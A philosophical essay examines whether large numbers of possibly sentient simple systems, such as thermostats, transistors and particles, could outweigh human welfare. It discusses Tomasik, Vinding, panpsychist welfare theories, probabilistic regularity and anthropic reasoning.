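Tomasik's deeper reason for including electrons is that he thinks words like "conscious" and "suffering" work like "chair" and "table". A waist-high boulder on a beach is a little like both a chair and a table, and it becomes more like a table if someone adds a cloth and salt shakers. There is no further fact about whether it is really a table. In the same way, he thinks, we apply "suffering" to physical processes that resemble our clearest examples to varying degrees. He compares a simple reinforcement learner to the boulder because it slightly fits the concepts of both pleasure and pain but fits neither well.

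He expresses this as a formula for the moral value of a physical process P:

value(P) = Σ value(C) × plausibility(P, C)

The sum covers every concept C that we might apply to the process, and the plausibilities add up to 1. Tomasik's example is killing an enemy in a video game. Seriously frustrating someone's goals might have a value of −100, but the enemy barely has goals. If we give that description of the killing a plausibility of one in a million, it adds only −0.0001 to the sum.

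The graded view also multiplies welfare by a small number, but that number represents how much a system matters rather than how likely it is to matter. In the toy case at the start, there was a 999,999 in a million chance that no welfare was at stake. On the graded view, each system certainly matters by a tiny amount, so fanaticism is no longer the issue and a probability threshold would exclude nothing. The argument still depends on the claim that enough tiny amounts can outweigh large ones.

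The graded view also limits what science can settle. If sentience is a hidden fact, people might one day become nearly certain that reinforcement learners feel nothing, and the concern would go away, as Tomasik acknowledges in his 2014 paper. If sentience is a concept we apply, we could learn more about how a program works, but we would still have to decide how much its resemblance to an animal matters.

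The same freedom makes the argument less persuasive to anyone who doesn't share Tomasik's attitude. A person who believes in hidden facts about sentience cannot set the credence to zero just because the consequences are inconvenient. But if the credence expresses concern, someone who has studied electrons carefully and feels no concern for them has not made a factual mistake. Tomasik says he feels a little empathy for a water droplet because, like him, it is a collection of molecules that responds to its surroundings. This explains his view but gives others no reason to adopt it.

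Tomasik also raises an objection to averaging across different views of how much atoms matter. Suppose we are torn equally between two views, one on which an atom matters 10^-60 as much as a human and one on which it matters 10^-100 as much. If we fix the value of a human at 1, an atom's average value is about 5 × 10^-61, and the 10^80 atoms in the observable universe together matter as much as 5 × 10^19 people. That is far more than the roughly 10^10 people who exist. If we instead fix the value of an atom at 1, a human is worth 10^60 atoms on one view and 10^100 on the other, or about 5 × 10^99 on average. Now 10^10 people are worth 5 × 10^109 atoms, far more than the 10^80 that exist. The two calculations reach opposite conclusions even though only the unit has changed. This is a version of the two-envelopes paradox, and he regards it as one of the better objections to the claim that a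 small chance of panpsychism makes physics dominate.

### People who feel no pain

Magnus Vinding replies to the factual version of the case in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*. Like Tomasik, he writes about how to reduce suffering. He grants that nobody can rule out suffering in bacteria or particles, but he thinks discussions of the possibility are often too agnostic, given what we know.

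Vinding's first piece of evidence is that some people have genetic conditions that seem to remove pain, suffering or both. Their brains still contain countless particles and living cells, and still process information in many ways. He concludes that none of these is enough to produce suffering. The same argument applies to anyone who is currently comfortable, so it doesn't depend on rare conditions.

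Such a brain might contain suffering that the person cannot access. Some medical evidence supports this. People whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated may say they cannot see an object yet reach for it with their left hand, which the right hemisphere controls. Tomasik also cites a survey of German doctors who used the sedative midazolam during endoscopies. The doctors described patients who moaned, screamed and had to be held down, though most remembered nothing afterwards.

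Vinding replies that even if part of the brain suffers without the person's awareness, the processes a person consciously accesses also involve particles, cells and electrical signals. If suffering were a generic feature of such things, it should show up in those processes too.

This reply works against the idea that particles' feelings add up to the feelings of the person they compose, but less well against the idea that each particle suffers separately. Tomasik uses a thought experiment in which the citizens of China simulate a brain by passing messages over telephones and walkie-talkies. The simulated mind might be relaxed and happy while every citizen was tired and miserable, because it would have access to its own thoughts but not to theirs. A person who sees a blue sky might likewise have no access to any experience in the electrons involved. If particles suffered separately, people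 who are not in pain would report exactly what they report now, so their reports are hardly evidence against such suffering.

Saying that the suffering is hidden protects the hypothesis from this evidence without supporting it. The sedated patients screamed and struggled, and they had brains that normally produce pain. We have no comparable sign of distress in particles unless we already accept that repulsion is one.

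Vinding's second argument is that suffering in animals depends on specific genes and neural structures. If suffering were present in very simple processes, we should expect it to be associated with a much wider range of structures. He allows that another kind of system might produce suffering differently, but he thinks it unlikely in anything without even a remote analogue of those structures.

A defender of Tomasik could answer that biologists can only study suffering that affects behaviour or speech, so they may have identified what makes suffering detectable rather than what makes it exist. The evidence is limited but still counts, because we usually infer what something depends on from the cases we can study. In those cases, altering a specific mechanism can remove pain while leaving most of the brain's activity intact.

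The effect on the swamping argument depends on the system. With the one-in-a-million guesses for credence and welfare, the transistors made up to 2018 matter as much as 13 billion people. If Vinding's evidence lowers the credence tenfold, the figure falls to 1.3 billion, well below the number of people alive. But if a sentient atom would have 10^-35 of a human's welfare, the credence for atoms has to fall below about 10^-35 before people outweigh them. Lowering it that far from one in a million would take evidence about 10^29 times as likely if atoms don't suffer as if they do. The study of pain genes and neural structures cannot plausibly provide evidence that strong.

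Vinding's third argument is an analogy. Nobody thinks we should be agnostic about whether electrons want to go to a Taylor Swift concert to share it with their Instagram followers, because we know that this desire requires advanced cognitive abilities and an understanding of a culture. Vinding suggests that suffering also depends on complex structures, but that we don't notice this because suffering feels simple.

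He acknowledges that the concert desire is much more specific than suffering, and that the analogy should therefore lower our credence less in the case of suffering. The difference may be larger than he allows, because the desire is about concerts and followers, and a system that cannot represent either cannot have it. A newborn can be in pain without representing anything so elaborate. Tomasik and Vinding disagree about whether suffering needs a complex mechanism of another kind, and the analogy cannot settle that. It does show that an experience can require much more machinery than introspection reveals, so the simple feel of pain is no reason to expect it in simple things.

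Tomasik could also accept the comparison. He holds that consciousness, life and beauty, like suffering, come in degrees, so everything has some of each. By the same reasoning, an electron would want, to an extremely small degree, to attend the concert. A reader who finds that claim meaningless, and not just surprising, has a reason to doubt that a faint resemblance to suffering is a small amount of suffering.

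## Whether the experience of a particle could be good or bad for it

Tomasik argues from the behavior of electrons, whereas most panpsychists today argue from what physics leaves out. Physicists describe charge as a tendency to repel like charges and attract opposite ones, and mass as a tendency to resist acceleration and attract other masses. The philosopher Mørch explains in *Does Dispositionalism Entail Panpsychism?* that panpsychists think something must have these tendencies, and that we know only one kind of property that seems to be more than a tendency, which is the quality of our own experience, such as how red looks. Russellian panpsychism, named after Bertrand Russell, holds that charge and mass are themselves some simple kind of experience, and that physics describes what they do.

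Panpsychism attracts philosophers who think that no physical description could explain why pain hurts but who also doubt that a nonphysical soul could move a body. Roelofs and Buchanan (2018), in *Panpsychism, intuitions, and the great chain of being*, add that if consciousness is a basic property, it is simpler to suppose that it accompanies the other basic properties everywhere than that it appears only in certain organs of certain organisms.

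Panpsychists call the experience of a fundamental thing micro-experience. It may be utterly unlike ours, but they mean the word "experience" literally. Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism*, ask what panpsychism would imply for electrons. The swamping argument requires that electrons be conscious and that things can go better or worse for them, either because their experience feels good or bad or because they have welfare for some other reason.

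### Which things would be conscious

Panpsychists agree that fundamental things and human beings are conscious. *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?* (Roelofs and Kuske 2024) shows that they disagree about nearly everything else. Universalists think that every object and every collection of objects has some consciousness. Since n things form 2^n collections, 10^80 atoms would give 2^(10^80) possible subjects. Biopsychists think that only fundamental things and living organisms are conscious. Others think that consciousness combines wherever information is most integrated, so a plant's cells might be conscious although the plant is not. Cosmopsychists think that the fundamental conscious thing is the universe as a whole. On some versions of their view, electrons have no consciousness, in which case N might be close to 1.

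Panpsychism gives little support to concern for thermostats. A universalist would call a thermostat conscious, but would say the same of a thermostat and the nearest doorknob taken together. A biopsychist would say that only the thermostat's particles are conscious, and a brick of the same weight contains about as many. The same reasoning applies to processors and learning programs. Panpsychism therefore mainly supports the particle version of the swamping argument.

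### Whether pain could come from painless parts

Gottlieb and Fischer argue that conscious electrons would probably have valenced experience. They start from two constraints proposed by the philosopher Pat Lewtas. The first is that micro-experience should be no more complex than it must be to explain human experience. The second is that the explanation should have no gaps, so that someone who knew everything about the micro-experiences and their arrangement could in principle deduce what the whole person feels.

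Suppose Jane watches a sunset. An electron in her brain need not see pink and yellow stripes, but its experience cannot be so bare that it leaves the colours she sees unexplained. Now suppose she falls and breaks a bone. Gottlieb and Fischer don't see how anyone could deduce the badness of her pain from parts whose experience had no valence. They also cite Itay Shani, who argues that feelings, rather than colours or other sensations, are the most basic kind of experience.

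Some philosophers explain valence in terms of something else. On one theory, a sensation is unpleasant because the person wants it to stop, and on another, pain is a kind of command. Gottlieb and Fischer answer that people become panpsychists because they think such explanations of experience fail, so panpsychists have little reason to accept one for valence.

Roelofs and Kuske call this the genetic argument and question its premise that valence is irreducible. They suggest that valence might arise when elements that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant blend or combine in a particular way. Freud had a similar idea in his later work, where raw excitations must be "bound" before the pursuit of pleasure can govern them.

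This is a good reply because it explains one kind of experience by another, which a panpsychist can accept while denying that physics can explain experience. Panpsychists need such explanations anyway, since few would want to say that electrons experience the smell of garlic. A dissonant chord can be unpleasant although none of its notes is unpleasant alone. The analogy is imperfect, because the listener's brain may supply the unpleasantness, but it shows that someone can believe that particles are conscious without believing that they suffer. Roelofs and Kuske do not say which elements would combine into pain, or how, so the genetic argument remains a reason to take seriously the possibility that particles have good or bad experiences.

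### What an electron's behaviour could tell us

Tomasik likens the repulsion between two electrons to pain. Roelofs and Kuske point out that the same movement is also consistent with the electrons liking distance or enjoying being pushed. A particle at rest between balanced forces might be perfectly content or constantly frustrated.

Anyone who accepts the genetic argument should conclude from this symmetry that electrons feel pleasure or pain and that we can't tell which. But if we doubt that argument, we can take the symmetry as evidence that electrons feel neither, because their behaviour is too simple to match either pattern.

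Roelofs and Buchanan give another reason to favour the second conclusion. They think we are poor at detecting experiences unlike our own, so a thing that seems unconscious might have an alien form of consciousness. But we know suffering from our own case, and with enough effort we should be able to recognise it elsewhere. If nothing about an electron suggests suffering, that is evidence that it doesn't suffer. This evidence is weak, because we learned to recognise pain in creatures that can cry out, protect an injury and avoid its cause in future, and an electron could do none of these things even if it were suffering.

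Mørch's theory of causation suggests a closer link between forces and feelings. She argues that pain makes people try to avoid it because of how it feels. Someone who steps on a nail may keep walking for some other reason, but Mørch finds it inconceivable that the feeling alone could make a person seek more of it. In her view, pain and pleasure give us our only clear idea of how one thing could make another happen. If physical causes also have real power over their effects, and if we can form any idea of that power, it must be something like the power of pain and pleasure to make us act. This implies that the force between two electrons involves something like pleasure or pain.

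Mørch (2019), in *The Argument for Panpsychism from Experience of Causation*, finds versions of this idea in Leibniz, Schopenhauer and William James. Spinoza remarked that a stone flying through the air would, if conscious, believe it was flying by its own will, and Schopenhauer added that the stone would be right.

One can resist the argument by following David Hume, who held that causes are regularly followed by their effects and that we know of no further power connecting them. Another objection is that people with a medical condition called pain asymbolia seem to feel pain without trying to avoid it. Mørch replies that the evidence suggests their pain feels different from normal pain. But even if she is right about causation, an electron that moves away from another could still be either avoiding closeness, which would go with pain, or pursuing distance, which would go with pleasure.

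### Welfare without pleasure or pain

A being might not need valenced experience, meaning something like pleasure or pain, to have moral status or welfare. Narrow sentientism is the view that only beings with valenced experience have moral status, meaning that they matter for their own sake. Broad sentientism extends moral status to every conscious being. Gottlieb and Fischer draw a parallel distinction between theories of welfare. On the valenced-state theory, a being's life can go well or badly only if it is capable of valenced experience. On the phenomenal theory, the capacity for any experience is enough.

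Gottlieb and Fischer test the phenomenal theory with an imaginary being called Grey, whose only experience is of a uniform, unchanging grey field. He finds it neither pleasant nor unpleasant, so it seems nothing could be good or bad for him. But many philosophers believe that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they bring pleasure. Some also hold that having an experience is itself a kind of knowledge. If both views are right, Grey has one good in his life, and so might an electron. They add that panpsychism doesn't limit electrons to a single experience.

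In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers defends broad sentientism under the name "consciousness sentientism". He imagines philosophical Vulcans, who perceive, think and pursue goals such as advancing science but never feel pleasure or pain. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive. He also considers people whose feelings are extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it would be strange if a Vulcan, who differs from them only slightly, did not matter at all.

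The Vulcan example is convincing largely because Vulcans have projects, which an electron presumably lacks. Roelofs and Kuske describe an intermediate position, motivational sentientism, which holds that a being needs conscious states that give it reasons to act in order to have moral status. That would include Vulcans but not obviously electrons. The philosopher Declan Smithies imagines a creature closer to an electron, a blob on the ocean floor that has occasional experiences of brightness and nothing else. Chalmers is somewhat inclined to give the blob partial moral status, but he is much less sure about it than about the Vulcans.

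Even if Grey and the blob matter, they give the swamping argument little support. Grey's one good never varies, so his life could not go better or worse while it lasted. Electrons like him would also add value to the universe but no suffering, and suffering is what worries the writers who take the swamping argument most seriously.

### How much one electron would matter

Even if electrons have welfare, each might matter very little. Gottlieb and Fischer consider two ways to justify this view. One is to give a unit of welfare less weight when it belongs to a being of lower moral status. In their example, we can save either five humans or 2,500 pigs from losing five units of welfare each. If pig welfare counts for a thousandth as much as human welfare, helping the humans is worth 25 and helping the pigs 12.5. The other way is to weigh all welfare equally but suppose that pigs have less of it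 to lose. If each pig can lose only 0.005 units, the totals are the same.

It is hard to say what a lower moral status would rest on. One candidate is replaceability, since a new rosemary bush can make up for one that dies but a new child cannot make up for the loss of another. But if consciousness made humans irreplaceable, it would make conscious electrons irreplaceable too. Basing irreplaceability on self-consciousness instead would seem to make infants replaceable. Many philosophers also think that all experience includes some awareness of oneself, in which case conscious electrons might have it too.

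Gottlieb and Fischer then consider how much welfare a being can have over its whole life, which depends on how much it can have at one time and how long it lives. Electrons last as long as the universe and, if Lewtas is right, have experiences continuously, without breaks for sleep. Gottlieb and Fischer conclude that an electron's total capacity for welfare could be greater than that of any other kind of being, and that it is hard to dismiss even a single electron as trivial. They also argue that this has no practical consequences, since nobody can tell which events help or harm an electron.

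Their argument from lifespan depends on a further assumption about how much an electron feels at each moment. The universe is about 14 billion years old, or about 170 million human lifetimes of 80 years. An electron with a billionth of a person's welfare capacity per unit of time could by now have had at most about a sixth of a human life's welfare. With 10^-35 of a person's capacity, it could have had at most about 2 × 10^-27 of a human life's welfare. A long enough future could make up any such shortfall, but this repeats Tomasik's argument from the long run for a single particle. Lifespan also makes no difference when we compare all electrons with all humans at a given moment.

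### Conscious parts of the human body

Panpsychism may also imply that there are conscious beings much larger than electrons, including parts of our own brains. Coleman (2025), in *Panpsychism's problem of evil?*, presents this possibility in a letter from "Vincent", who believes he is Coleman's visual cortex. Vincent processes images whenever Coleman's eyes are open, and often while Coleman sleeps. He is frustrated, though not in pain, because he can't choose what to look at, move a body or have friends. He points out that a cat has a life of its own with only 300 million neurons, while he has several billion. The circuits that handle pain and nausea may be worse off than he is.

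A panpsychist could say that consciousness combines only in whole organisms, and so deny that Vincent, the supposed subject in Coleman's visual cortex, exists. Coleman objects that a rule based on complexity would exclude cats before it excluded a human visual cortex, so a rule that excluded the cortex but not cats would have to be made up for that purpose. Mørch has argued that two subjects cannot share one experience, but Coleman thinks Vincent could have his own visual experiences while copies of their contents appear in Coleman's mind.

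Vincent is sympathetic in the letter because he has language, friends to envy and a knowledge of philosophy. Coleman admits that Vincent may be mistaken about exactly what he is. A visual cortex that had only visual experience would not know what it was missing, so it is hard to see why it would be frustrated. Without that frustration, Coleman's case depends on the claim that a life of pure service is bad for a complex conscious being even if it doesn't mind.

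Coleman does not estimate how many such beings a person contains. If it were a hundred, the world's eight billion people would contain 8 × 10^11, and the break-even value would be 0.01. A credence of one in ten and a tenth of a person's welfare would be enough for them to matter as much as humanity. These values are less extreme than those for atoms, so a panpsychist has more reason to worry morally about Vincent than about any particular electron. But there are too few beings like him to outweigh people by many orders of magnitude.

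### Four ways out for panpsychists

In *The Normative Problem for Panpsychism*, Morozov (2025) considers four strategies for panpsychists who believe that consciousness confers moral status but don't want to grant that status to everything.

Panpsychists could adopt narrow sentientism and deny that particles have valence. Morozov replies that we know nothing about what particles experience, and that uncertainty about whether a simple creature can suffer is a reason to be careful with it. He also poses a dilemma. If physical processes can explain valence, panpsychism loses its advantage over ordinary physicalism. If they cannot, valence must either be present in particles or appear from nowhere in brains, and panpsychists reject the idea that experience appears from nowhere. The dilemma leaves out Roelofs and Kuske's proposal that valence could be built out of other kinds of experience.

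A second strategy is panprotopsychism, the view that fundamental things have properties that are not experiences but produce experience when they combine in the right way. An electron would then have no experiences, and nothing could be good or bad for it. On the main version of the view, qualities such as painfulness exist everywhere, but nobody feels them until there is a subject. Morozov objects that this version no longer has to explain where the qualities come from but must instead explain where the subject comes from, which is just as hard. This objection makes panprotopsychism less attractive as a theory of consciousness but doesn't show that it is false, and any credence we give it is credence that particles feel nothing.

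Panpsychists could also hold that pain matters because of how a being evaluates it rather than how it feels. Particles presumably evaluate nothing. Morozov argues against this view by imagining a slime that feels pain but cannot think or evaluate its states, and a robot that functions just like a human, including evaluating its states, but feels nothing. He thinks it would be wrong to torment the slime for fun, while the robot's own welfare gives us no reason for concern.

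Finally, panpsychists could accept the conclusion and revise their ethics. Morozov names this strategy after the Manichaeans, an ancient religious group who believed that all nature had a soul and that even walking on the ground hurt it. Modern environmentalism makes the idea sound less strange, but he thinks people care about rivers and the climate mostly because humans and animals depend on them, which gives no support to concern for lifeless matter. He considers the whole problem a serious but not decisive obstacle for panpsychism.

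### Multiplying the steps

Someone's credence that particles are sentient can be lower than their credence in panpsychism. Mørch (2023) writes in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness* that most philosophers think consciousness is purely physical, while a significant minority prefer alternatives, including panpsychism. Given this disagreement, someone might give panpsychism a credence of 5%. The other figures in the table are also guesses, and each is conditional on the steps above it being true.

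| Step | Factor | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Panpsychism is true | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Individual particles are conscious | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Their experience has valence | 0.1 | 0.0025 |
| Share of welfare left after possible pleasure and pain cancel | 0.01 | 0.000025 |

The last factor in the table is the chance that valenced particles suffer overall minus the chance that they enjoy themselves. The table assumes these chances are 50.5% and 49.5%, so the expected suffering is a hundredth of the amount at stake. If pleasure and pain of the same size were equally likely, the expected welfare of a particle would be zero.

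The steps are related, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would make the product too small. Many panpsychists hold their view because they think experience can only come from experience, and the same conviction supports the genetic argument for valence. If panpsychism is true for that reason, particles with good or bad experiences are more likely than they now seem.

With these guesses, the credence that particles are sentient is 0.0025, or one in 400. That is 2,500 times the one in a million in the toy case, and people often act on risks of one in 400. The small number in the argument is now the welfare of each particle, and panpsychism implies almost nothing about that welfare.

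Suppose a sentient atom, or the electron in it, would have 10^-35 of a human's welfare. The Earth's 10^50 atoms would then count for as much as 10^50 × 0.000025 × 10^-35 = 2.5 × 10^10, or 25 billion people, about three times the number alive. If any one of the four factors were ten times smaller, humanity would count for more than the atoms. On the same figures, the 10^80 atoms in the observable universe would count for as much as 2.5 × 10^40 people, and the product of the four factors would have to fall by another 30 orders of magnitude for humanity to count for as much.

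## Whether a credence in thermostat sentience may be zero

If any factor in the calculation for particles had been zero, the number of particles would not have mattered. The quickest way to stop the swamping argument is therefore to give the sentience of a thermostat or an atom a credence of exactly zero, but the principle of regularity forbids this. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, states the principle as the rule that a rational person gives a proposition zero credence only if it is true in none of the possibilities she leaves open.

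### The case for regularity

One argument for regularity concerns learning. On the standard view, when we learn that B is true, our new credence in A should equal our old credence in A given B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) ÷ P(B)

Suppose scientists discover the physical basis of pain and find it in every thermostat, and that this result is 10^15 times as likely if thermostats are sentient as if they are not. Someone who started with a credence of one in a trillion that thermostats are sentient would now put the odds at about a thousand to one in favour. Someone who started at zero would stay at zero, because the probability that thermostats are sentient and scientists find this result cannot be larger than the probability that thermostats are sentient. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1980 that such a person "would stubbornly refuse to believe" some propositions whatever the evidence. Brian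 Skyrms asked in the same year how a proposition with a prior probability of zero could ever become more probable.

In 1955, Abner Shimony and John Kemeny used betting to argue against having zero credence in a proposition that could be true. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in a proposition should regard 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it is true. If her credence in thermostat sentience is zero, the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if thermostats are sentient is nothing, so she should be willing to give it away. She cannot gain by this, and she might lose. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) calls this an "almost-Dutch Book" argument. In an ordinary Dutch book, a person accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose her money, but here the loss is only possible.

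Easwaran rejects both arguments. He thinks that when a bet has an expected value of exactly zero, a bare possibility of loss can break the tie, so a person with zero credence may still refuse to give the ticket away. On learning, he points to Karl Popper's alternative to the formula above, which treats conditional credences as basic and allows credences conditional on evidence that had probability zero. Learning such evidence can raise another credence from zero to any value.

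In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek illustrates tie-breaking with an infinitely fine dart that lands at random between 0 and 1. One option pays a million dollars if the dart lands exactly on ½, and the other pays nothing. Both have an expected value of zero, but he thinks the first is better. Similarly, someone with zero credence in thermostat sentience could choose between two otherwise identical boilers by asking which would be better for its thermostat if thermostats were sentient. But if their prices differed by even a cent, she should buy the cheaper one. In *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, Thong (2023) argues that Hájek's and Easwaran's ways of ranking events with zero credence give wrong answers in some cases, so the rules for breaking ties are still in dispute.

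### Darts, coins and infinitesimals

The main argument against regularity is that some possibilities seem to have no positive probability. Suppose a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. The chance that the centre of its tip hits the line down the middle of the board is less than 1/n for every whole number n, because a strip 1/n as wide as the board contains the line and more. Similarly, a fair coin tossed forever could come up heads every time, but the probability of this is less than 1/2^n for every n.

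Lewis and Skyrms replied that such possibilities have infinitesimal credences, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. The mathematician Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s that the hyperreals, a consistent number system, contain such quantities.

Timothy Williamson argued that the probability of a fair coin landing heads forever must be zero, not infinitesimal. Suppose we toss one fair coin every second forever, and a second fair coin every second forever, starting one second later. Let x be the probability that the first coin always lands heads. The second coin faces the same kind of endless sequence, so its probability of always landing heads should also be x. From its second toss onwards, the first coin is tossed at the same times as the second coin, so its probability of landing heads on all of those tosses should be x as well. To land heads every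 time, the first coin must also land heads on its first toss, which halves the probability. So x = x/2, and x must be zero. A defender of infinitesimals has to deny that two endless runs of fair tosses are equally likely to be all heads. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* adds that under regularity, shifting or rotating a set of outcomes can change its probability.

Hájek describes the dispute as an arms race. If defenders of regularity add infinitesimals to the scale of credences, opponents can add infinitesimally spaced points to the dartboard. He credits Alexander Pruss with proving that opponents can always win, because some possibility must get zero whenever there are more possibilities than possible credence values. *Cardinality and Bayesian Regularity* (Pruss 2012) presents an argument of this kind. Easwaran objects that no physical fact about a person could make her credence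 one particular infinitesimal rather than another.

These are good reasons to reject regularity as a universal rule, but they don't justify zero credence in thermostat sentience. The dart's chance of hitting a particular point is so low because infinitely many equally likely points share a total probability of 1. The claim that thermostats are sentient has only one alternative, that they are not. The dart case therefore doesn't require us to put our credence in thermostat sentience below one in a trillion, let alone at zero.

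An infinitesimal credence would satisfy regularity and still defeat the swamping argument, as long as the number of systems is finite. An infinitesimal ε is smaller than 10^-80 divided by any positive whole number n, so 10^80 × ε is smaller than 1/n for every n. The roughly 10^80 hydrogen atoms in the observable universe would then together count for less than any ordinary fraction of a person, even assuming that a sentient atom would have as much welfare as a human. If the number of systems, N, is infinite, as it might be if vacuum fluctuations never stop, N × ε could be infinitesimal, an ordinary finite number or infinite, depending on which infinite number N is.

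But someone who chose an infinitesimal for this reason would be as stubborn as someone who chose zero. Easwaran shows that only evidence with an infinitesimal probability can raise an infinitesimal credence to an ordinary one. The discovery about the basis of pain would multiply ε by 10^15, and the result would still be infinitesimal.

### What kind of possibility regularity concerns

Whether a thermostat feels anything may not be a matter of chance, unlike whether a dart hits a line. Many philosophers think that water is H2O in every possible world, although chemists had to discover it. If pain is likewise identical to a certain process in nervous systems, there is no possible world in which thermostats feel pain. Tang's *Regularity Reformulated* compares several versions of regularity, and they give different answers about thermostats.

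| What regularity protects from a zero credence | Who formulated it | May thermostat sentience get zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the laws of logic allow | Shimony | No |
| Whatever is true in some possible world | Lewis | Yes, if thermostats could not have been sentient |
| Whatever is compatible with what we know | Robert Stalnaker | Yes, if we know that they are not sentient |
| Whatever is compatible with what a person believes | Hájek, who rejects it | Yes, for anyone who believes that they are not |
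| Whatever a person could be wrong to rule out, as far as reflection alone can tell | Tang | No, unless reflection alone shows that they are not |

We could use Lewis's version to justify a credence of zero only if we already knew that thermostats could not be sentient. The impossibility alone would not be enough, since we may reasonably be unsure whether a large odd number is prime until someone checks, even though one of the two answers is necessarily false. Tang notes that defenders of regularity would usually object to certainty about anything we have to discover from experience, because such evidence is always open to question.

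The versions based on knowledge and belief are too permissive to be much use to either side. If we know that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE, Stalnaker's version lets us be completely certain of it. Tang thinks this conflicts with the purpose of regularity, which is to keep us open to correction. Tang's own version serves that purpose best, and it forbids a zero credence unless the idea of a sentient thermostat is incoherent.

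### Whether "sentient thermostat" makes sense

Sebo rejects a probability of zero for sentience in microbes or present-day AI systems because we have no direct access to other minds, even if the right figure is astronomically low. He adds that some theories of consciousness, such as panpsychism, imply that both are conscious. The same reasoning applies to thermostats, but it does not establish how far above zero the credence should be.

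In 1997, Searle reviewed Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind* in The New York Review of Books and denied that simple systems such as thermostats have the structure that consciousness requires. Chalmers replied in a letter that this was the claim at issue, and that nobody can rule out panpsychism at the start of inquiry. Searle answered that thermostats, rocks and electrons "are not even candidates" for having the processes that cause consciousness. He argued that we know certain nervous systems produce consciousness, and that a general anaesthetic or a blow to the head can stop it.

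Searle's wording suggests a credence of zero, but his reasons support only a low one. He appeals to what biologists have discovered, and he allows that we can imagine conscious thermostats as science fiction. To justify zero, a critic would have to show that "the thermostat is in pain" is a category mistake, which applies a word to the wrong kind of thing. Hájek gives "Clinton is the number 17" as an example of a claim that can rationally have zero credence, because we can know without investigation that it is false.

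Wittgenstein held that we can say something has sensations only if it is a living human being or behaves like one. On this view, a person who wonders whether a thermostat hurts has misunderstood the word "hurts" rather than thought of a remote possibility. Shanahan (2024) makes the milder point that ascribing consciousness becomes more problematic the less human-like the candidate is.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, philosophers disagree about whether category mistakes are meaningless or are meaningful but neither true nor false. If "the thermostat is sentient" is a meaningless category mistake, there is nothing to have a credence in. The p in the formula would then be undefined rather than zero, and the swamping argument could not be made.

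However, Chalmers and Searle seem to have understood each other when they argued about thermostats, and nobody has a theory on which Clinton is a number. It is also hard to be certain that a sentence is a category mistake when competent philosophers argue that it is true. Suppose someone is 99% sure that talk of sentient thermostats is confused, but would give thermostat sentience one chance in a million if the talk makes sense. Her overall credence is then about one in a hundred million. It would be zero only if she were completely certain of a disputed theory of meaning.

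### Credences that are a range rather than a number

A person may feel that no single number expresses her doubt about whether thermostats are sentient. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek lists vague probabilities among those a genuine possibility can have, along with zero, infinitesimal and undefined ones. She could represent a vague credence as a range, such as from zero to one in a million.

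Suppose someone's credence that a transistor is sentient ranges from zero to one in a million, and that each of 10^22 transistors would have a millionth of a human's welfare if sentient. The transistors' total expected welfare then ranges from zero to that of ten billion people. If she acts on the highest credence in her range, transistors outweigh humanity. If she is bound only by what every credence in the range supports, she may put either transistors or people first. Easwaran mentions an argument by Adam Elga that no reasonable decision theory exists for imprecise credences like hers.

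A range that starts at zero also limits how much she can learn from new evidence. If she updates every credence in the range, the one at zero stays there. Even after the discovery about the basis of pain, her range could run from zero to almost 1.

### A credence above zero may still be too low

Even if regularity is right and the credence must be above zero, the argument also needs the credence to reach the break-even value for some class of systems. That value is about 8 × 10^-7 for transistors if a sentient transistor would have a millionth of a human's welfare, and 10^-35 for atoms if a sentient atom would have 10^-35 of a human's welfare. A credence of 10^-1000 in the sentience of atoms satisfies regularity but is low enough to make their expected welfare negligible.

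The credence in transistor sentience attaches to one hypothesis about the whole class, that whatever goes on in a transistor is enough for sentience. If factories double the number of transistors, that hypothesis is no less likely than before, so the expected welfare doubles. A critic might hope that the credence would halve instead, as each ticket's chance of winning does when a lottery with one prize doubles its tickets, but transistors do not compete for a single prize.

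The economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to make credences in Pascal's mugging shrink as the number of people at stake grows. If a stranger tells you that you alone can decide the fate of N people, only one person in that situation can be the decider, and the others are all among those affected. So your credence that you are the decider should be no more than about 1/N. If we apply the same penalty to the sentience of atoms, p = 1/N, and the formula gives N × (1/N) × w = w. All the atoms together would count only as much as one sentient atom, however many there were.

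This penalty has strange results as a general rule about which things are sentient. If a disease killed nine-tenths of all insects, each survivor would become ten times as likely to be sentient, even though its nervous system had not changed. A penalty for complicated hypotheses would not help either, since "all atoms are sentient" is simpler than most theories that draw a line somewhere. Hanson's reasoning is more plausible when applied to your own position, because it treats your being the person who decides as a surprising coincidence. Extending it to atoms would require supposing that you might have been an atom.

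### Why we find ourselves human

In *Ants are not Conscious*, Standish (2008) argues that our being human is evidence that ants are not conscious. If they were, a randomly chosen conscious animal would be far more likely to be an ant than a human.

He considers the objection that the same reasoning would lead him, as someone born in Australia, to the absurd conclusion that Chinese people are unconscious, because China has about fifty times Australia's population. He answers that about 80% of people are not Chinese, so it is not surprising that he is one of them. Because the result can depend on how we group individuals, he uses body mass instead of species.

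Smaller animals have more species and denser populations. Standish estimates from ecological data that the number of animals of mass m is proportional to m^(-3/2). The fraction of conscious animals heavier than M is then (M/m₀)^(-1/2), where m₀ is the mass of the smallest conscious animal. If consciousness extends down to worms of about a microgram, the chance that a random conscious animal weighs more than 10 kilograms is (10^10)^(-1/2), or one in 100,000. If it extends only down to ants, the chance is about one in 10,000. After allowing for his ignorance of which animals are conscious, Standish is 99% confident that not all animals of ant size or larger are. He is about 90% confident that not all mammals are conscious, which he considers too weak to support a conclusion.

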